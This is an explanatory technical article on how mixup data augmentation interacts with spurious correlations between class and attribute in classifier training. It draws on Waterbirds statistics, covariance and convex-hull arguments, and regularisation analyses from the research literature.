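# Mixup and under-represented combinations of class and attribute in classifier training

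## Classes, attributes and the mixup recipe

Mixup is a method of training classifiers, the programs that sort inputs such as photographs or comments into classes. It blends two training examples into one, for instance 70% of one photograph with 30% of another, and blends their labels in the same proportion. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as a remedy for memorisation in large neural networks. Other researchers have since tried it on a different problem, which arises when a class in the training data almost always comes with the same incidental property. If nearly every waterbird in the training photographs is on water, a classifier can do well by recognising water, but it will then fail on a gull in a wood.

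The *class* is the label the classifier has to predict. An *attribute* is an incidental property, here the background; papers also call it a domain, an environment or a bias label.

### The Waterbirds table

The usual test case is Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut the birds out of an existing collection of bird photographs and pasted them onto new scenes: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. Seabirds and waterfowl, from albatrosses to mallards, form the class "waterbird", and every other species is a "landbird". In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, give the resulting counts:

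| Class | Water background | Land background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 | 1,113 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 | 3,682 |
| Total | 1,241 | 3,554 | 4,795 |

A *group* is one combination of class and attribute, so the Waterbirds dataset has four groups. Waterbirds on land are scarce because waterbirds are the smaller class and only one in twenty of them appears on land.

A classifier that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, correctly labels all 1,057 waterbirds on water and all 3,498 landbirds on land. That is 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It mislabels all 56 waterbirds on land and all 184 landbirds on water.

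The background is a *shortcut* for this classifier, an attribute that the classifier relies on and that predicts the class in the training data but not in general. The shape of the bill would be a *core feature*, one that defines the class and keeps predicting it when the background changes. The 240 images whose background points to the wrong class are *conflicting examples*. They are the only evidence in the training set that the class depends on the bird rather than the background.

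Sagawa and colleagues removed the association between bird and background from the test set. Half of the waterbirds are on water and half on land, and the same is true of the landbirds, so the background carries no information about the class and the background-only classifier would get half of the test images right. They balanced the test set partly because, with the training proportions, the rare groups would have had too few test images for a reliable estimate. The test set has 5,794 images, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and another 1,199 are used for validation, which means choosing settings such as the strength of a penalty. The validation set is also balanced. People with skewed data will often have only a skewed validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues expect that to make tuning harder and noisier.

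Average accuracy can hide the failure even when the test set is balanced. The "average test accuracy" in their results weights each group by its share of the *training* set, so the background-only classifier again scores 95%. Papers on the problem therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 0% for the background-only classifier.

*Ordinary training* means minimising the average loss over the training examples as they stand. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. With n examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), a classifier f, and a loss ℓ that measures how far a prediction is from the label, the quantity to minimise is

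(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the terms in that sum. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, in this way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set and 60.0% on the worst group. The worst-group accuracy is higher than that of a classifier that used only the background, but still too low. Yet the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so it had fitted the rare group without learning enough from it to classify new birds of the same kind reliably.

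That looks like memorisation, but preventing it with a strong penalty on large weights lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training to 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, while average test accuracy stayed at 95.7%. A network that cannot fit every example and is trained to minimise the average loss can perform badly on a small group with little effect on that average. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the strong penalty but minimised the loss of the worst group instead, a method known as group DRO. Worst-group test accuracy rose to 84.6%.

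*AIM* (2025) describes a harsher version of the data set, Waterbirds-100%, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, so two of the four groups are empty. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* that the task could then be renamed "water background or land background" without changing any training label. The labels alone therefore don't determine whether the classifier should learn birds or backgrounds. The counts in the table are for the 95% version.

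Two other data sets are common. CelebA, as Sagawa and colleagues use it, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces. The class is hair colour (blond or dark), the attribute is gender, and the smallest group is the 1,387 blond men. CivilComments, in the version from the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), has 450,000 online comments. The class is toxic or non-toxic, and the attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities, which makes 16 groups.

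Class and attribute are much less strongly associated in CelebA than in Waterbirds. Yao and colleagues measured a Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, of 0.31 for CelebA and 0.87 for Waterbirds. Yet ordinary training gave a lower worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 41.1% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. The strength of the association is therefore not enough to predict how badly a classifier will fail.

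### Training on blends of two examples

Zhang and colleagues were concerned with ordinary training in general, not with groups. The average loss measures the classifier only at the n training examples, and a large enough network can bring that loss close to zero by memorising them, which leaves its behaviour on other inputs unconstrained. The paper gives two symptoms of this problem: networks can fit randomly assigned labels, and alterations too small to see can change the prediction for an image (such altered images are called *adversarial examples*).

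The standard remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images and slight rotations. But someone has to know which alterations are harmless for the particular data. Each copy also keeps the class of its original, so this kind of augmentation does not cover the space between classes.

Mixup covers that space with straight lines. Take two training examples at random, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ), where x is the list of pixel values and y is a label vector with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. Pick a *mixing weight* λ between 0 and 1, and form

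x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Training then minimises the usual loss on (x̃, ỹ) instead of the original examples. Zhang and colleagues mixed each batch with a shuffled copy of itself and found that this worked as well as drawing two separate batches. The extra computation is negligible.

Suppose xᵢ is a waterbird on water, xⱼ is a landbird on land, and λ = 0.7. A pixel with brightness 0.2 in the first image and 0.8 in the second gets 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. The result resembles a double exposure, with a faint landbird and a faint forest over the waterbird and its lake. If (1, 0) stands for waterbird and (0, 1) for landbird, the label vector of the blend is (0.7, 0.3). The loss is cross-entropy, which multiplies each label share by the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that class. With p for the predicted probability of "waterbird", it comes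 to

ℓ = −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

A prediction of p = 0.99 gives a loss of 1.39, p = 0.9 gives 0.76, and p = 0.7 gives the minimum, 0.61. On an unmixed waterbird the loss would be −ln p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Mixing therefore penalises a confident prediction on a blend and favours one that matches the proportions. The label depends only on the classes of the two birds, because the formulas have no term for the background.

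The mixing weight λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is symmetric around one half. The parameter α sets how thoroughly the images are mixed. At α = 1, every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. When α is small, λ is mostly near 0 or 1 and one image dominates. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the draws give one image more than 90% of the weight, compared with a fifth at α = 1 and about 6% at α = 2. As α shrinks towards 0, mixup becomes ordinary training, and as it grows without limit, every blend becomes an even average. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy and that large values led to underfitting, where the network doesn't fit even its training data well. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of images in ten classes, they used α = 1, and the test error of one network fell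 from 5.6% to 4.2%. These are average errors on test images that resemble the training images, and they did not report accuracy by group.

Blending the images and blending the labels both matter. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tried variants of mixup at two strengths of weight penalty. At the better strength for each method, full mixup had a median error of 4.24% and ordinary training 5.18%. Blending the images but keeping only the label of the dominant one gave 5.17%. Blending only images of the same class gave 5.23%, no better than ordinary training. Several methods for rare groups mix images within a class, so if they work, it must be for a different reason than full mixup does on CIFAR-10.

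The clearest evidence that mixup reduces memorisation comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. Ordinary training fitted nearly all of the false labels and ended with a test error of 16.6%. Mixup with α = 8 left most of them unfitted and ended at 6.4%. This helps when the unusual examples are mislabelled, but in Waterbirds they are labelled correctly. A classifier that relies on the background cannot distinguish a waterbird on land from a mislabelled landbird, and the weight-penalty experiment on Waterbirds suggests that a network can do badly on a rare group once it can no longer memorise that group.

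Two variants of the recipe recur in work on rare groups. *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) pastes a rectangular patch of one image into the other instead of averaging all the pixels, and divides the label according to area. *Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) averages the network's internal representations of the two inputs at a randomly chosen layer, and averages the labels as before. This makes mixing possible for text, which has no pixels to average. Yao and colleagues use manifold mixup for CivilComments, CutMix for CelebA and the original recipe for Waterbirds.

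### What mixing could change in such a table

There are three ways mixup might help a classifier trained on a dataset like Waterbirds, and they are easy to confuse because a single accuracy figure can reflect all of them.

Mixup might add combinations that the table lacks. A blend of a waterbird on water and a landbird on land contains a waterbird with some forest behind it, and such images might substitute for the missing waterbirds on land.

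Mixup might change how often training uses each group. Random pairing does not, since waterbirds on land keep their 1.2% of the total weight on average, but a rule for choosing pairs easily can. If both images must share a class and differ in background, as in one form of *selective mixup*, every pair of waterbirds includes one of the 56 on land. *Resampling*, which draws the rare groups more often, has a similar effect without blending.

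Mixup might instead make predictions change gradually from one training example to the next, which is the effect Zhang and colleagues wanted. This *smoothing* applies to whatever feature the classifier uses, whether that is the bird or the background.

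## What a mixed example adds to the table of classes and attributes

The Waterbirds dataset has too few photographs of waterbirds on land. Mixup would be an obvious remedy if blending photographs produced more of them, but whether it does depends on what counts as adding an example to an under-represented cell of the table.

A mixed example can add to the table in two ways. It can join the rare group, which requires an image that looks like a waterbird on land and the label "waterbird". Or it can fall between groups, with a label that is part waterbird and part landbird, or a background that is part water and part land. A new member of the rare group contradicts the shortcut of predicting the bird from its background as directly as a real example from that group does. An in-between example contradicts it only if its label and background don't match.

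To see where a blend falls, code the class as y = +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and the attribute as a = +1 for water and −1 for land. The four groups become the corners of a square, with the waterbirds on land at (1, −1). Mixing two images with weight λ gives the coordinates

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

ã = λa₁ + (1 − λ)a₂

The number ỹ is the blended label on a scale from −1 (landbird) to 1 (waterbird), so a blend of 70% waterbird and 30% landbird has ỹ = 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The number ã, which does not appear in the training data, is the same calculation for how much of the blend comes from photographs with water in them. A blend of 70% waterbird on water and 30% landbird on land is therefore at (0.4, 0.4), on the diagonal between the two common groups.

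To belong to the rare group, a blend must have coordinates at or near that group's corner, and the picture must also look like a member of the group. Averages of categories often don't look like any category. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) gives the example of averaging a female and a male patient, which can produce a record that is 50% female and 50% male.

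The group mixup in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* (2022) is meant to keep mixed examples close to the rare group. It blends each rare image with a common image of the same class, drawing the rare image's weight uniformly between 0.5 and 1. A waterbird on land is mixed with a waterbird on water, so the class value ỹ stays at 1 and the attribute value ã falls between −1 and 0, with an average of −0.5.

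*Just Mix Once* (2022) mixes common with rare images and treats each blend as a draw from a "mixed-up group", one for every value of the mixing weight. The paper argues that training then can't rely on spurious group patterns, because each example belongs to a slightly different group. But different groups can share the same spurious pattern. The points (0.4, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) belong to different in-between groups, and the background predicts the label perfectly at both. The pattern remains if ỹ and ã are still correlated over the whole set of blends, and for random pairs this correlation can be calculated exactly.

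### Random pairs leave the correlation unchanged

Suppose mixup draws the two images independently of each other and of λ. The covariance of ỹ and ã is the average product of their deviations from their means. Each deviation is a weighted sum of two parts, one per image, so the product has four terms:

- The first image's class with its own background contributes λ² Cov(y, a).
- The second image's class with its own background contributes (1 − λ)² Cov(y, a).
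- The class of either image with the background of the other contributes nothing on average, because the images are independent.

Averaging over λ gives

Cov(ỹ, ã) = E[λ² + (1 − λ)²] · Cov(y, a)

Replacing a with y in the same steps gives the variance of ỹ, and replacing y with a gives the variance of ã. The covariance and both variances shrink by the same factor. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so the factor cancels and the correlation does not change.

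For a Beta(α, α) distribution the factor works out as (α + 1)/(2α + 1). It is 2/3 at α = 1 and about 0.86 at α = 0.2, and it approaches 1/2 as α grows. With the Waterbirds counts and α = 1, the result is:

| Quantity | Original images | After random mixup |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of class | 0.713 | 0.475 |
| Variance of background | 0.767 | 0.512 |
| Covariance | 0.641 | 0.428 |
| Correlation | 0.867 | 0.867 |

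The correlation of 0.87 equals the Cramér's V that Yao and colleagues measured, because the two measures have the same absolute value when both variables are binary.

In *A Generalized Theory of Mixup for Structure-Preserving Synthetic Data*, Lee, Im and Kim (2025) prove the general result for any pair of numerical variables and any distribution of the mixing weight. The proof requires the same weight for both variables, which holds here because a single λ applies to the bird and its background. It also requires independent pairs, so a rule that picks pairs by class and attribute breaks that condition and can change the correlation.

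So little happens because most pairs contain only images from the common groups. These make up 90% of all pairs, and every blend they produce has ỹ = ã. The chance that a random pair contains at least one of the 56 waterbirds on land is 1 − (1 − 56/4,795)², or 2.3%, which gives about 111 such blends in one pass over 4,795. The other image in the pair is a landbird on land in 73% of these cases and a waterbird on water in 22%.

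Mixup also moves the rare examples away from their corner. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) shows that training on blends is equivalent to a two-step procedure: shrink every input and label towards the average of the training set, then add zero-mean random perturbations. At α = 1, the shrinkage moves each example a quarter of the way to the average. The average Waterbirds image has coordinates (−0.54, −0.48), because landbirds and land backgrounds dominate. A waterbird on land therefore moves from (1, −1) to (0.62, −0.87) before the perturbation. Lee and colleagues describe this shrinkage as emphasizing representative examples over those in the tails of the data. The common groups shrink towards the average too, so the shrinkage doesn't change the association between class and background.

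### Why a least-squares classifier does not change

Because random mixup leaves correlations unchanged, it also leaves a linear least-squares classifier unchanged. This classifier predicts the class as a weighted sum of features plus a constant, with weights chosen to minimise the average squared error. With one feature, the best weight is the covariance of feature and class divided by the variance of the feature. Random mixup multiplies both by the same factor, so the weight stays the same. With many features, the same argument applies to the full covariance matrix. The constant depends only on the weights and the means, and mixup changes neither. Carratino and colleagues conclude that mixup has no effect on linear least-squares regression, and Lee and colleagues give a shorter proof from the correlation result.

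A made-up example shows what this means for a shortcut. Suppose a program extracts two scores from each Waterbirds photograph. The bird score equals y plus random noise with a variance of 1, because the shape of a bill is hard to read. The background score equals a exactly. With the training counts, the least-squares prediction is

0.15 × bird score + 0.71 × background score − 0.11

For a typical waterbird on land, with a bird score of 1 and a background score of −1, the prediction is −0.67, so the classifier mislabels it as a landbird. It also mislabels a typical landbird on water, with a prediction of 0.45. If mixup blends the scores and classes of random pairs, the noise in the bird score shrinks by the same factor as everything else, and the fit over all possible pairs gives the same three numbers. The classifier still relies on the background because, even after random mixing, the background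 is easier to read than the bird and nearly always matches the class.

The theorem covers a linear model with squared error, while the networks in the experiments are non-linear and use cross-entropy. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) partly extends the conclusion by showing that, for linear models on high-dimensional Gaussian data, mixup and ordinary training very probably learn the same classifier, even with cross-entropy. For networks, Carratino and colleagues find that mixup adds penalties on how the prediction varies with the input. Random mixup can therefore change what a network learns, but any change comes from smoothing or from the particular network and loss, because the association between class and attribute is no weaker in the blends than in the original data.

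### Corners that averages cannot reach

The correlation summarises the whole set of blends, but a single blend might still be in a useful position. Every mixup blend lies in the *convex hull* of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points with non-negative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

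An average can reach the corner (1, −1) of the square only if every image in it is a waterbird on land, because no image has a class coordinate above 1 or a background coordinate below −1. Random mixup draws two such images about once in 7,300 pairs, which is less than once per pass through Waterbirds. The blend would have the rare group's coordinates, but it would still combine two of the same 56 photographs of waterbirds on land.

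If the training set has no waterbirds on land, mixup cannot produce an example at that corner, (y, a) = (1, −1). Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study this version of Waterbirds, in which the training set has the other three groups and the test set has all four. All three training groups satisfy y ≤ a, so any average of them does too. The blends lie in the triangle between the three corners, and the closest they come to (1, −1) is the centre of the square, (0, 0), where the label is half waterbird and half landbird.

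Blending more images does not help. *Multi-Sample ζ-mixup* (2022) averages many images instead of two and reports more realistic blends than mixup's, but its weights are still non-negative, so the blends stay in the same triangle.

Negative weights do help. Mahajan and colleagues point out that the missing group is a combination of the other three with weights +1, −1 and +1:

(landbird, land) − (landbird, water) + (waterbird, water) = (waterbird, land)

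In coordinates, (−1, −1) − (−1, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, −1), and the weights still add up to 1. The set of all combinations whose weights add up to 1 is the *affine hull*, which for these three corners is the entire plane. *Compositional Risk Minimization* applies this arithmetic to log-probabilities, not to photographs.

Zhang and colleagues asked in the original mixup paper whether the method could extrapolate beyond the training data. Lee and colleagues allow λ to fall somewhat below 0 or above 1, to keep the variance of the data from shrinking. This moves a blend past one of its two images, along the line through them. But (1, −1) is not on the line through any two of the other three corners, so no weighting of two images can reach it, and it takes one image from each of the three groups.

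If only the two common groups have examples, as in Waterbirds-100%, negative weights can't produce the missing combinations either. Mixing (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives (2λ − 1, 2λ − 1), so every blend lies on the line ỹ = ã, even when λ is outside the usual range. The missing combinations, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), are not on this line, which is the affine hull of the two observed groups. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, within their framework, generalising beyond the affine hull of the observed groups is impossible.

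On the diagonal, the share of "waterbird" in the label always equals the share of water photographs in the blend, so a classifier that measures only the background can match the blended labels exactly. Mixing does not remove the ambiguity that Liu and colleagues pointed out in the original labels, because the blended training set for birds is identical to the one for backgrounds.

More generally, the blends are computed entirely from the original images, so they can't add information about waterbirds on land. They don't necessarily lose information either. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* proves that, for six or more points from a continuous distribution, the midpoints of all pairs are almost always enough to determine the original points. Mixup can still change which of the many classifiers that fit the data a network learns, but this depends on how the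 network responds to the blends.

### Two pairs with the same midpoint

The case for replacing rare images with common ones is strongest at the centre of the square. An even blend of a waterbird on water and a landbird on land has the coordinates (0, 0) and a half-and-half label, and so does an even blend of a waterbird on land and a landbird on water. If the two blends were also the same input, mixup could use common images to produce an example that otherwise requires rare ones. In Waterbirds, the common pair is about 360 times as frequent as the rare pair, making up 32% of random pairs compared with 0.09%.

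The inputs do coincide if each input is the sum of a part that depends only on the class and a part that depends only on the attribute. *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) analyses such a model. Each input is a list of numbers with two blocks. The first block has average yμ_c, where y is the class and the vector μ_c represents the core features, and the second has average aμ_s, where a is the attribute and μ_s is the vector that represents it. The random noise around these averages has the same distribution in every group.

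An even blend of the two common groups then has the average

½(μ_c, μ_s) + ½(−μ_c, −μ_s) = (0, 0)

and an even blend of the two rare groups has the average

½(μ_c, −μ_s) + ½(−μ_c, μ_s) = (0, 0)

The noise in both kinds of blend has half its original variance. The two kinds follow the same distribution, so no classifier can determine from a blended input which pair produced it.

A mixed example at the centre, where the two diagonals cross, does nothing to correct the shortcut, because its half-and-half label fits both a classifier that uses only the core block and one that uses only the attribute block. The two classifiers differ only away from the centre. At λ = 0.7, the common pair gives the average input (0.4μ_c, 0.4μ_s) with ỹ = 0.4, which both classifiers can fit. The rare pair gives (0.4μ_c, −0.4μ_s) with the same label, which only the core classifier can fit.

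In photographs the features don't add, because a bird hides whatever is behind it. Waterbirds, with its pasted birds, makes this easy to check. Take one waterbird, one landbird, one lake and one forest, keep both birds in fixed positions, and swap the scenes. Let the brightness be 0.9 for the waterbird, 0.3 for the landbird, 0.5 for the lake and 0.1 for the forest. The even blends have these pixel values:

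| Position of the pixel | Blend of the common pair | Blend of the rare pair |
|---|---|---|
| Outside both birds | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Inside the waterbird only | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Inside the landbird only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Inside both birds | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The blends differ in the areas that only one bird covers. In the common pair the forest shows through the waterbird, and in the rare pair the lake does. A network could in principle use this difference, but both pictures show two translucent birds in two overlaid scenes, and neither is a picture of a waterbird on land. *FIXED* (2022), a paper on classifiers that must work in new domains, uses a schematic drawing to make a similar criticism, that mixup "generates unrecognizable synthetic data".

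The combination with weights +1, −1 and +1 also goes wrong on pixels, because the birds hide the background. It works outside both birds, where forest minus lake plus lake leaves forest. Inside the waterbird only, it gives 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.9 = 0.5 instead of the waterbird's 0.9. Inside the landbird only, the two copies of the landbird cancel and leave a landbird-shaped patch of lake where there should be forest.

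A blend of 70% waterbird on water and 30% landbird on land does not weaken the link between forest and landbirds, even though it shows a waterbird with some forest, because the label changes with the background. As the forest's share rises from 0 to 30%, the waterbird's share of the label falls from 100% to 70%. In a real image of a waterbird on land, the background is entirely forest and the label is still entirely "waterbird".

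CutMix can produce a more convincing picture. If a patch cut tightly around a waterbird happens to cover the landbird in the other photograph, the result is a waterbird on land with a rim of lake around it. But if the patch covers a quarter of the picture, the label is 25% waterbird and 75% landbird, so the one blend that resembles the rare group has a mostly wrong label.

### Averaging internal representations

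Manifold mixup averages representations instead of pixels. This could avoid the double exposure, in which one picture shows through the other, because a representation could use one set of numbers for the bird and another for the background, much as in the Gaussian model. A half-and-half mix would then describe an intermediate bird in an intermediate setting.

This works only if the layer where the mixing happens retains information about the bird. A network that relies on the shortcut may have discarded much of that information, in which case averaging two representations mostly mixes backgrounds. Bird and background must also contribute additively, so that the representation is u(y) + v(a) plus variation within the group. If the gull's contribution is different in front of a forest than in front of a lake, the average of the common pair and the average of the rare pair are different points,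 as they are with pixels.

Additivity is a strong assumption. Some theoretical work on new combinations of attributes makes a related assumption, that an image is the sum of contributions from its separate factors. Mahajan and colleagues call this restrictive because it leaves little room for the factors to interact and allows only one image for each combination. They instead assume that the contributions add in the logarithm of an image's probability, which allows many different images for each combination. Their assumption is about the distribution of images and does not imply that a network's representations add.

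If representations were perfectly additive, the vector for a waterbird on land would be u(waterbird) + v(land). With examples of only the other three groups, it could be computed exactly as the average for waterbirds on water, minus the average for landbirds on water, plus the average for landbirds on land. Mixup with ordinary weights could not produce this vector, because its blends stay in the convex hull of the representations, as they do for pixels.

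The least-squares result also holds when the features are the representations in a trained network's last hidden layer. If the network is frozen, these representations are averaged over random pairs, and only the final linear layer is refitted by least squares, that layer is the same as without mixing. Mixing pixels before they enter the frozen network could give a different final layer, because the representation of a blended photograph is generally not the average of the two original photographs' representations.

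Manifold mixup normally trains the whole network on the blends, so the representations might become more additive during training. However, training on the blended labels only weakly favors representations that separate the bird from the background. In Waterbirds, nine out of ten random pairs come from the two common groups, and for those pairs a representation of the background alone can match every label.

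## How random mixup smooths a decision boundary

Random mixup leaves the association between bird and background as strong as before, but it changes how a network's predictions vary from one input to the next.

A classifier is smooth if a small change in the input changes its prediction only a little. It ignores a shortcut if changing the shortcut by any amount leaves the prediction the same. Suppose the classifier's score is a function f(x, s) of a core feature x and a shortcut s. Smoothness depends on the size of the slopes of f in every direction, while ignoring the shortcut requires the slope along s to be zero. A classifier that moves gradually from "landbird" to "waterbird" as the scene gets wetter is smooth, even though it relies entirely on the background. If a classifier instead jumps between the two labels at a certain bill length, it ignores the background but is not smooth.

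### A step or a ramp

If a single feature is −1 for every landbird in the training set and +1 for every waterbird, ordinary training evaluates the classifier only at those two values. Any classifier that is right and certain at both has zero loss, whatever it predicts in between. Its prediction could switch abruptly at 0 or at 0.9, but a switch at 0.9 would misclassify a new waterbird at 0.8 as a landbird.

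Mixup fills the gap between the waterbird cluster at x = 1 and the landbird cluster at x = −1 with blended examples. A blend with weight λ on a waterbird and 1 − λ on a landbird lies at x = λ − (1 − λ) = 2λ − 1, so the waterbird share of its label is λ = (1 + x)/2. The best predicted probability of "waterbird" equals that share, so it rises linearly with x and is 50% at x = 0 and 75% at x = 0.5. The decision boundary, where the probability is 50%, is midway between the clusters.

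With more training points along the line, the ramp can bend, but only at those points. Baena, Drumetz and Gripon prove in *A Local Mixup to Prevent Manifold Intrusion* that, for one feature and uniformly distributed mixing weights, the function with the lowest mixup loss is linear between neighbouring points.

Logistic regression can't follow the ramp exactly, because its predicted probability is an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), where w is the weight. Under ordinary training, the loss on the two clusters is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows, so the curve gets steeper throughout training. With clusters of equal size and α = 1, the mixup loss has a minimum at w ≈ 3.5, where the predicted probability is 97% at x = +1 and 85% at x = 0.5.

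### What the mixup loss penalises

For networks with many inputs, Carratino and colleagues rewrote the mixup loss as an ordinary loss plus penalties. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) independently did the same, with a simpler derivation, in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*

It starts from the fact that the cross-entropy on a blended label is a weighted average of the losses for the two classes. On average, then, nothing changes if each blend carries the whole label of one of its two images, chosen at random with probability equal to that image's weight. Call the chosen image xᵢ and the other xⱼ. The training example becomes

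x̃ = xᵢ + a(xⱼ − xᵢ), with label yᵢ

where a is the share of the other image. The image with more weight is more likely to supply the label, so a tends to be small. At α = 1 it averages one third. Mixup is therefore equivalent to keeping each label and moving the image, on average, a third of the way towards another training image.

The next step is a Taylor expansion of the loss in powers of a. Let f(x) be the log-odds of "waterbird", pᵢ the predicted probability of "waterbird" for image xᵢ, and yᵢ = 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. Write ∇f for the slope of f with respect to the input, ∇²f for its curvature, and x̄ for the average training image. Up to second order, the mixup loss is the ordinary loss plus three terms:

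- R₁ = E[a] · average over i of (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)·(x̄ − xᵢ)
- R₂ = ½E[a²] · average over i and j of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) [∇f(xᵢ)·(xⱼ − xᵢ)]²
- R₃ = ½E[a²] · average over i and j of (pᵢ − yᵢ) (xⱼ − xᵢ)ᵀ ∇²f(xᵢ) (xⱼ − xᵢ)

R₁ is large when the score for the right class rises steeply from the centre of the data to the example, so it discourages confident predictions. R₂ penalises the squared slope in the directions in which training images differ. Its weight, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), is greatest when the prediction is 50% and close to zero when the prediction is near 0% or 100%. R₃ depends on the curvature, so it is zero for ReLU networks, whose output consists of linear pieces.

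The direction xⱼ − xᵢ is the part of R₂ that matters for shortcuts. Between a waterbird on water and a landbird on land, both the bird and the background change. R₂ penalises the total change in the score, regardless of how much comes from each.

Carratino and colleagues instead expand around the shrunken examples, and their slope penalty has a different target. It pulls the network's slope towards that of a linear least-squares model fitted to the shrunken data. In each example's term of the penalty, that example gets extra weight in the fit. In the Waterbirds illustration with two scores, the least-squares weights were 0.15 for the bird and 0.71 for the background, so this penalty would mostly pull a network towards a linear model that itself uses the shortcut. Near the 56 waterbirds on land, the extra weight makes the target depend more on the bird, but those images supply only 1.2% of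 the terms.

The blended labels support the slope penalty. Shrinking a label towards the average is a form of *label smoothing*, which replaces a label of 100% with something lower. This keeps the classifier from becoming certain, so pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) stays away from zero even for easy examples. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this is one reason blending the inputs but not the labels works poorly.

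Moving an image a third of the way to another is a large step for a Taylor expansion, which is reliable for small ones. But when Carratino and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, its training and test curves closely followed those of real mixup. They left out the curvature term because it made training unstable.

Zhang, Deng and colleagues use the penalties to explain why mixup helps against adversarial examples. For logistic regression and ReLU networks that classify the training data correctly, they prove that the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss when each input is altered slightly in the most harmful way. A low mixup loss therefore implies some resistance to small alterations. The result does not cover large alterations, such as replacing a lake with a forest.

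### How many examples the boundary needs

Smoothing can also help training find the boundary from fewer examples. *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries* (Oh and Yun, 2023) studies two equally frequent Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix, Σ/κ. A larger κ makes the classes more separable because the points in each class lie closer to their mean. The classifier is logistic regression without a constant term.

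For such data, the most accurate classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹μ. Oh and Yun study how many training examples are needed for the learned weights to point in nearly that direction. Under ordinary training, the number has to grow exponentially with κ. When the two classes are far apart, their training examples leave a wide gap, and many boundaries separate them perfectly. Gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, whose weights point roughly along μ instead of Σ⁻¹μ. With mixup, a number that grows with κ² is enough, because blends of the two classes fall inside the gap and show where the boundary should be.

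Mixup improves the direction of the weights more than the accuracy on similar data. If the clouds are far apart, a boundary at a somewhat wrong angle still classifies nearly every new example from them correctly. The angle would matter if the background stopped matching the bird, but Σ⁻¹μ is the best direction only when the test data come from the same clouds as the training data. If one of the features is a background that reliably matches the class, the best classifier for those clouds uses it, and training with mixup finds that classifier from fewer examples. The model also has no rare groups because each class forms a single cloud, whereas each class in Waterbirds has two groups.

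### Blends that contradict real examples

A ramp between two examples is a poor guess if a real example of another class lies between them. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, call this problem *manifold intrusion*, where the manifold is the set of valid inputs. Averaging a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5" can produce something very like an "8", which mixup labels as half "1" and half "5". No classifier can fit both that label and the real eights, so it underfits. On a version of CIFAR-100 with a fifth of the images, Guo and colleagues found that a badly chosen α made accuracy worse than without mixup. Their remedy, AdaMixUp, uses an extra network to learn which mixing weights avoid intrusion.

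*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* constructs a data set on which a classifier that minimises the mixup loss provably misclassifies a training example. The data set has three points on a line, with class 1 at 0 and 2 and class 2 at 1. An equal blend of the two outer points lands on the middle point but is labelled class 1.

When α is very large, every blend is an even average, so the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Of the nine ordered pairs, two combine the outer points and produce a point at 1 labeled "class 1". Only one, the middle point paired with itself, produces a point at 1 labeled "class 2". The best prediction for the middle point is therefore class 1, with probability 2/3. In the paper's experiment, a two-layer network classified the middle point correctly with α = 1, giving class 1 a probability of 16%, but misclassified it with α = 32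 and α = 128, where that probability rose to 60% and 65%.

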